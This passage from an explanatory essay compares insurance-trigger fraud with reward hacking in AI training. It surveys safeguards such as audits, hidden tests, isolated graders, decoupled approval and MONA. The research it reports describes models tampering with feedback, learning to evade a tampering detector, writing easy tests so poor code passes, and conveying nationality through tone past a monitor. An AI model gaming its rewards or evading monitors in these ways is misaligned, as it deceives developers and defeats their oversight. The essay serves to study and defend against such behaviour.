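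The parties also had the means and the time to object. Fifteen investors had funded the bond, and the money was due by 1 December, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*. The investors were specialist funds, insurers and asset managers with a direct interest in challenging a doubtful figure. The calculation agent confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), which left weeks to object before the deadline. The recipient was also a government, so it could not have deleted its account and disappeared.

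The independent calculation agent stops either side from deciding for itself whether the storm qualified, and it should catch errors in applying the contract. But it starts from the Hurricane Center's figures, so protection against a false measurement comes from elsewhere. If those figures were false, even a perfect calculation would produce a false payout, just as a correct calculation from a false rainfall index did in Colorado.

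The same kind of bond is much more exposed to tampering when interested parties help produce the measurement it depends on. In 2017, according to U4, the World Bank issued a $320 million pandemic bond that would pay in stages as deaths reached certain numbers. People on the ground have to count those deaths, and they often work for governments that may need the money. A count can also be wrong simply because health services are overwhelmed.

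Jamaica's more secure trigger came with basis risk. When Hurricane Beryl hit in 2024, the bond paid nothing because the storm narrowly missed the required air pressure, although the prime minister had declared the island a disaster area (Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025)). Central pressure is a property of the whole storm, which is partly why it is hard to tamper with and also why it is an imperfect guide to the damage in any one town.

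The replacement bond, issued in 2026, provides $200 million of cover and is designed to match payouts more closely to damage. It divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, and pays from 30 to 100 percent of the total, depending on the storm's strength. The payout therefore jumps from nothing to $60 million when a storm just qualifies. If the contract relied on a thermometer beside a public road, a jump that large would give people a strong incentive to tamper with it. In this bond, it mainly gives Jamaica and the investors a reason to argue over the Hurricane Center's estimate.

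Crop insurers face the same trade-off in reverse. India's plan for a rain gauge in every village council area should make payments match farmers' losses more closely, but it also puts the gauge that determines each farmer's payment within walking distance of the farmer, which makes tampering easier.

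## What the cases suggest for AI training signals

The fraud cases suggest several safeguards for payout triggers, and most have a counterpart in AI training. These parallels are inferences, and only experiments can show whether a safeguard works on a model. For several safeguards, the experimental evidence is thin or mixed. The most thoroughly studied defences, decoupled approval and myopic optimisation, have no close equivalent in insurance. They change what a model learns from, so that some kinds of tampering no longer raise its reward.

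### Checks that fail for different reasons

At Shrigonda, the humidity sensor helped expose a false rain reading because tampering with the rain gauge did not affect the sensor. A developer can try something similar by having several graders score a model's work, but those graders are often language models themselves and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on school-level maths problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models, one of them the model being trained, that a solution was correct. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but after long training it kept rising while true accuracy fell. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier research in which groups of graders also reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, partly because they shared errors, and Mango's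 three exchanges failed in much the same way.

A different kind of check worked better in *Gaia2* (2026). An agent in training had learned to write output that confused the language model judging it, and so got credit for failed tasks. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) ties part of the reward to a fixed rule for correctness, which a judge's biases can't influence. Both are brief accounts of fixes to particular systems, so they don't show how often this would work. Extra checks also carry a risk, because every component added to a reward is something else for the model to exploit, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

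### Totals that must balance

AI developers can run a check like an electricity company's energy balance by comparing a model's improvement on tests it can see with its improvement on tests it can't. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for models that try to make programs faster, and calls the difference the hacking gap. If a program runs 1.5 times as fast as the original on the public test but only 0.9 times as fast on the private one, the gap is 0.6.

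This comparison identifies the suspect program, whereas the energy balance can't identify which customer's meter is wrong. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because a program that suits only the public examples can produce the same gap as one that interferes with the timer. Developers also have to keep the private test out of training, because rewarding the model for a small gap would make that test another target.

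### Random audits

Technicians who visited the rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas found cut wires that nobody could have detected from the rainfall index. Visits are expensive, so an insurer can make only some of them. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, calls this costly state verification, in which the insurer can pay to find out the truth about a claim and selects claims to check either at random or because of warning signs.

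In training, an audit could be an expert's careful review of a random sample of the model's work. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, the developer audits 10 percent of passes, and a faked pass found in an audit scores −10. A faked pass then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10), or −0.1 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds one time in five earns 0.2 on average, so training favours honest work. But if the auditors miss half of the fakes they review, a faked pass earns 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, and training favours tampering despite the large penalty.

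*EvilGenie* (2025) uses a low-effort form of audit: it holds back a random 30 percent of the test cases for each programming problem, up to ten, without telling the model. This can expose a solution that has memorised the visible answers. But *EvilGenie* is a benchmark, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained against the hidden cases. The hidden cases also come from the same set as the visible ones, so a solution with a bug that no case in the set detects will pass both.

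Developers can audit the grader too. *Gaia2* changes correct solutions, some in ways that should keep them valid and some in ways that should not, and checks whether the grader classifies both kinds correctly. A technician could test a rain gauge similarly by pouring in a measured amount of water and checking the reading.

### Graders and records out of reach

Nobody in Jamaica could change a hurricane's air pressure, but Enemalta's technicians handled the meters as part of their job. Models often have similar access to their graders. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit that found models could game more than 15 percent of the tasks in five public benchmarks.

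*BenchShield* (2026) compares protections by working out which known cheating routes each would close. Running the grader in a separate environment closes most of them and doesn't require another AI model as a monitor. Partial measures do less. For example, making the task files read-only closes only a third of the routes in one category and narrows those in two others.

Other recent benchmarks combine several such measures. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) runs the grader in its own container (an isolated software environment) and gives the final test once, with no feedback the model could use to try again. *sudo L7* (2026) copies in the marking criteria only after the model has finished, and takes the grade directly from the grader instead of a file the model could edit.

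Isolating the grader can't prevent all tampering, because the grader still has to read the model's work. The agent in *Gaia2* misled its judge through the work it submitted, without needing access to the judge's files. Similarly, the landowner who dries out soil before a carbon measurement changes the result without touching the sensor.

Car-Pass exposes odometer fraud because the seller can't alter the readings that garages have already reported. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies a similar principle by logging every command a model runs and every file it reads or changes. It then uses fixed rules to check the log for cheating. The benchmark scores correctness and integrity separately, because a model can cheat and still produce the right answer.

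These rules can find only the kinds of tampering that somebody thought to describe. The log also loses value if it becomes part of the reward, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. A log held by the developer protects against changes by the model, but not against changes by a developer who wants a better score. In Churu, where the insurer's side held the official figures, the farmers needed their own copies.

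### Delay and averaging

A one-day hold on large withdrawals would have given people at Mango time to act. A developer can also wait for a slow, careful check before giving a reward. But waiting until the end of a long task has a drawback in training that it doesn't have in insurance. The model has more steps in which to influence the measurement, and training can then reinforce the early steps that made a false result possible.

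Lenders average prices over time, and developers can similarly combine many scores, but some ways of combining them can lead to more hacking than others. Some systems use a process reward model, which scores each step of the work as well as the result. According to research described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, adding up the step scores was a main cause of hacking with these models, and using the lowest future score instead reduced it substantially.

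Suppose a grader gives one solution 0.9 on each of its first three steps and 0.1 on the last, and gives another solution 0.8 on each of its two steps. The first solution is flawed but has the higher total, 2.8 to 1.6. If solutions are ranked by their lowest step score instead, the second is ahead, 0.8 to 0.1. A lender that uses the lower of the current price and the average price protects itself in much the same way. However, under this rule a good solution gets a low score if the grader wrongly marks down a single step.

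### Decoupled approval

These safeguards make tampering harder to do or easier to notice. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead tried to remove the incentive to tamper. They assumed that an agent could interfere with any feedback it received, and asked how it could still learn the intended task.

In their method, a supervisor gives each action a score, called approval, for how desirable it is, including its later consequences. Because the supervisor has already considered the future, the agent can be short-sighted and always choose the action with the highest expected approval. This isn't enough to prevent tampering, since an action that corrupts the feedback can still raise its own score.

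Decoupling deals with this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). It carries out one and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other, called the query action. Training then uses that feedback to make the query action more or less likely.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback the agent receives.

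| Action | Average feedback, ordinary training | Average feedback, decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, only tampering gets the extra 10. With decoupling, the agent is tampering during half of the queries about each action, so both actions get an extra 5 on average. Working keeps its lead of 1, so training makes working more likely.

In the mathematical version, the agent in state s asks about action k and receives δ(s, k) + c(s′). Here δ is the true approval and c(s′) is the corruption in the state that follows the action it took. Training moves the policy in the direction ∇log π(k | s), which makes k more likely, by an amount proportional to the feedback. Since the action and the query are independent, the corruption contributes

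E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)] = 0

because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is always zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The feedback passed through blocks in the room, so an agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The approval agents described below learned by policy gradient, the method shown in the equation.

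| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on true rewards gained nothing by tampering, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably came from knocking into the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval produced the same rate. With Q-learning instead, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from short-sighted approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

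Penalizing the agent when the detector flagged tampering did not reduce tampering, although the detector had caught every previously unseen case of tampering by ordinary agents. The agent trained against the detector learned to evade it, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. The tampering rate rose from 78 to 84 percent with the penalty, but rates for ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the rise doesn't show that the penalty made tampering worse.

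The guarantee assumes that tampering raises the feedback equally for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise the feedback only for questions about itself, for example by persuading the supervisor that it was a good idea. They also assumed accurate approval, and in the experiment this came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, without seeing their results.

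### Short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", developed the short-sighted part of this approach for language models. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, which takes at least two actions, none of them enough alone. The method addresses only multi-step hacking.

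An ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later:

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's judgement, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Under MONA, the overseer estimates how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what happens next. Suppose an early step would make a later measurement easier to fool. In ordinary training, the later reward reinforces that step, but under MONA the step's reward depends only on the overseer's estimate at the time, even if nobody detects the later hack.

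The researchers prove a version of this claim. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct tests that were too easy, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

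In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the summaries avoided the word but conveyed nationality through their tone, and a monitor rarely noticed. The model trained with MONA did not do this. In the last setting, a small grid, an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera, and it learned to do so under ordinary training but not under MONA.

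The protection depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the result, the hacking returned, because the approval had become another measurement of the outcome. They warn against basing approval on a prediction market for the same reason, since traders might predict a high score without saying that it would come from a hack.

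MONA may also prevent a model from learning strategies that are better than people can foresee, because an overseer won't approve a good move that it doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge.

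Newer work shows how hard it is to provide good approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original data from the camera setting to confirm that the agent hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. The best version still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. The agent may have trained too little, since these were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original. The runs are also a weak test of whether hacking would return, because the agent hardly did anything.

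Approval of individual steps can also become a target. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model was rewarded for good steps as well as for the result. Late in training, its step scores rose while its results got worse. It kept gathering evidence without finishing, and 44.1 percent of its attempts ran out of time or space, compared with 0.3 percent when only the result was rewarded. Reducing the weight on step scores to zero partway through training largely solved this. But this fix requires a trustworthy measure of the result, and MONA is meant to work without one.

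*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes another compromise, in which a grader decides whether the model has solved the task and a separate signal withholds credit from steps with clear errors, such as invalid commands. This avoids rewarding those steps just because the result was good, but the model still learns from the result, so the incentive that MONA is designed to remove is still there.

### How steeply to reward a signal

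Payouts that rise gradually would remove the jump that made the Paris temperature so valuable, but they would still reward false readings, as in Colorado. Economists have studied how steeply a payment can safely rise in models of costly state falsification. Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner explain in *Insurance Claims Fraud* (2021) that in these models a policyholder can pay to distort a loss so that the insurer can't verify it, and the cost of the distortion, rather than an audit, limits the fraud.

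*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share a risk. One has a certain income and doesn't mind risk. The other has an uncertain income, dislikes risk, and can falsify the publicly observed amount at a cost. Full insurance would pass every dollar of change in the uncertain income to the first person. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify keeps the payment to the first person constant over the lowest incomes, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. The risk-averse person therefore keeps some of the risk.

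An example from Lauzier (2021), *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, can illustrate the limit on the slope. An entrepreneur can secretly borrow money to make profits look higher. Suppose the contract pays the entrepreneur $10 if profit is $50 and $80 if it is $100, and borrowing costs 10 percent. If the true profit is $50, the entrepreneur can borrow another $50, report $100 and collect $80. Repaying the loan costs $55, which leaves $25, more than the $10 for reporting the true profit. The financier could instead pay $25 for a profit of $50. The entrepreneur would end up with the same amount in every case, and the financier would keep the $5 that had gone on interest. The two payments would then differ by $55, exactly the cost of the manipulation.

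This argument works when each extra dollar of manipulation costs the same. Lauzier shows that if the cost per dollar rises with the amount manipulated, the best contract sometimes tolerates manipulation, because a steep reward also encourages useful effort. Insurers face a related trade-off. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, find that when audits can't deter exaggeration, a liability insurer does best to pay less than a dollar for each additional dollar claimed.

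*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) applies similar reasoning to tests that end in approval or rejection. Its main example is a carmaker that can make a car's emissions look lower during a test. The carmaker always wants approval and can falsify secretly, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. One large lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. The regulator wants to approve only cars that actually meet the standard, and commits to a test design in advance.

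The best test sets a stricter standard than the real one and gives some cars below the stricter standard a chance of approval. That chance is the top approval rate minus the burden of falsifying up to the stricter standard, measured in percentage points of approval, or zero if the burden exceeds the top rate. Suppose the real standard is 0, the test's standard is 5, the top approval rate is 100 percent, and each point of falsification is as burdensome as losing 15 percentage points of approval.

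| Car's true result | Chance of approval without falsifying | Actual chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 100%, after falsifying |
| 0 | 25% | 100%, after falsifying |
| −1 | 10% | 10% |
| −2 | 0% | 0% |

A carmaker with a result of 3 or 0 breaks even by falsifying, and by assumption it then does what suits the regulator. All cars that meet the real standard pass, and most that don't are rejected. The scheme has to approve a few bad cars to remove their makers' incentive to lie. If falsification costs enough, the regulator can approve every good car and no bad ones.

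The chance of approval rises steadily up to the test's standard instead of jumping, which supports avoiding sharp thresholds. An earlier version, Perez and Skreta's *Test Design Under Falsification*, reaches a similar design with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades.

These models imply that a training reward should not rise faster than the cost of faking the measurement. This is an extrapolation, since the models concern people who weigh costs. A farmer has to drive to the gauge to tamper with it, but an AI that edits a test file may face no deterrent except a penalty the developer has built into the reward. If nothing deters faking, only a flat reward is safe, and an AI can't learn from a flat reward. Halving every reward wouldn't help, because the same actions would still score highest. Developers would have to make tampering harder or penalise it, and then limit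 how steeply the reward rises to match that deterrent.

Perez-Richet and Skreta reach a related conclusion about detection. If the person deciding can observe falsification, a good grade can lose value as the amount of falsification grows. Observing falsification helps most when falsifying is easy, and when falsifying takes no effort, no test can be useful unless falsification is observed. But their best test lets good candidates falsify their way to a pass, which would be a bad idea in training, because a model rewarded for tampering whenever its work was good might learn to tamper when it wasn't.

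### Fraudsters and trained models

Hearing about a prison sentence may deter a farmer who has never tampered with a rain gauge, but in training, a negative reward changes a model only after it has tampered and the developer has noticed. Undetected tampering earns the full reward, so training makes it more likely. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

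Warnings can still influence a language model. In tests by Efroni, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 15.9 percent of runs under the basic instructions and in none of 88 runs when told not to read the files that made cheating possible. METR had seen a much smaller effect with o3. Even where a warning works, training may weaken its effect if the model sometimes ignores the warning and earns a reward.

The number of attempts matters too. A rancher can tamper during only so many storms in a season, whereas a model may attempt tasks millions of times in training. If it tampers successfully once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will include about ten successes for training to reinforce. Tampering too rare to concern an insurer could therefore become common. Some hacks also spread between tasks. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* finds that a hack carries over to new problems if it is tied to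 a general form, but not if it is tied to one particular answer.

A model can also corrupt its training signal without anything like intent. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can strengthen an unwanted bias, even if the model is unaware that it is being trained. If its better answers also promote a certain brand, people will choose them for their quality, and training will reinforce the promotion too. Checks for concealment would miss this problem because the model is not hiding anything.

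The hardest difference is that some AI results may be impossible to check. A technician can inspect a rain gauge, and a buyer can look up a car's earlier mileage, but for some tasks that developers want AI systems to do, such as original research, nobody may be able to tell whether the result is right. Audits and private tests then have nothing reliable to compare it with. MONA can still work, but only if the overseer can judge whether each step is sensible.

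Developers have advantages that insurers lack. They can repeat a task with one detail changed, whereas nobody could rerun a Colorado storm with the gauge uncovered. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality to show that it caused the ordinary model's decisions. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, or return to a copy saved before the tampering began.

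Retraining is a less certain remedy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that in Denison and colleagues' 2024 experiment on reward tampering, neither training against milder gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behaviour. A developer can instead use a detector to decide whether to release a model, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. Keeping the detector out of training helps it remain useful as a final check.
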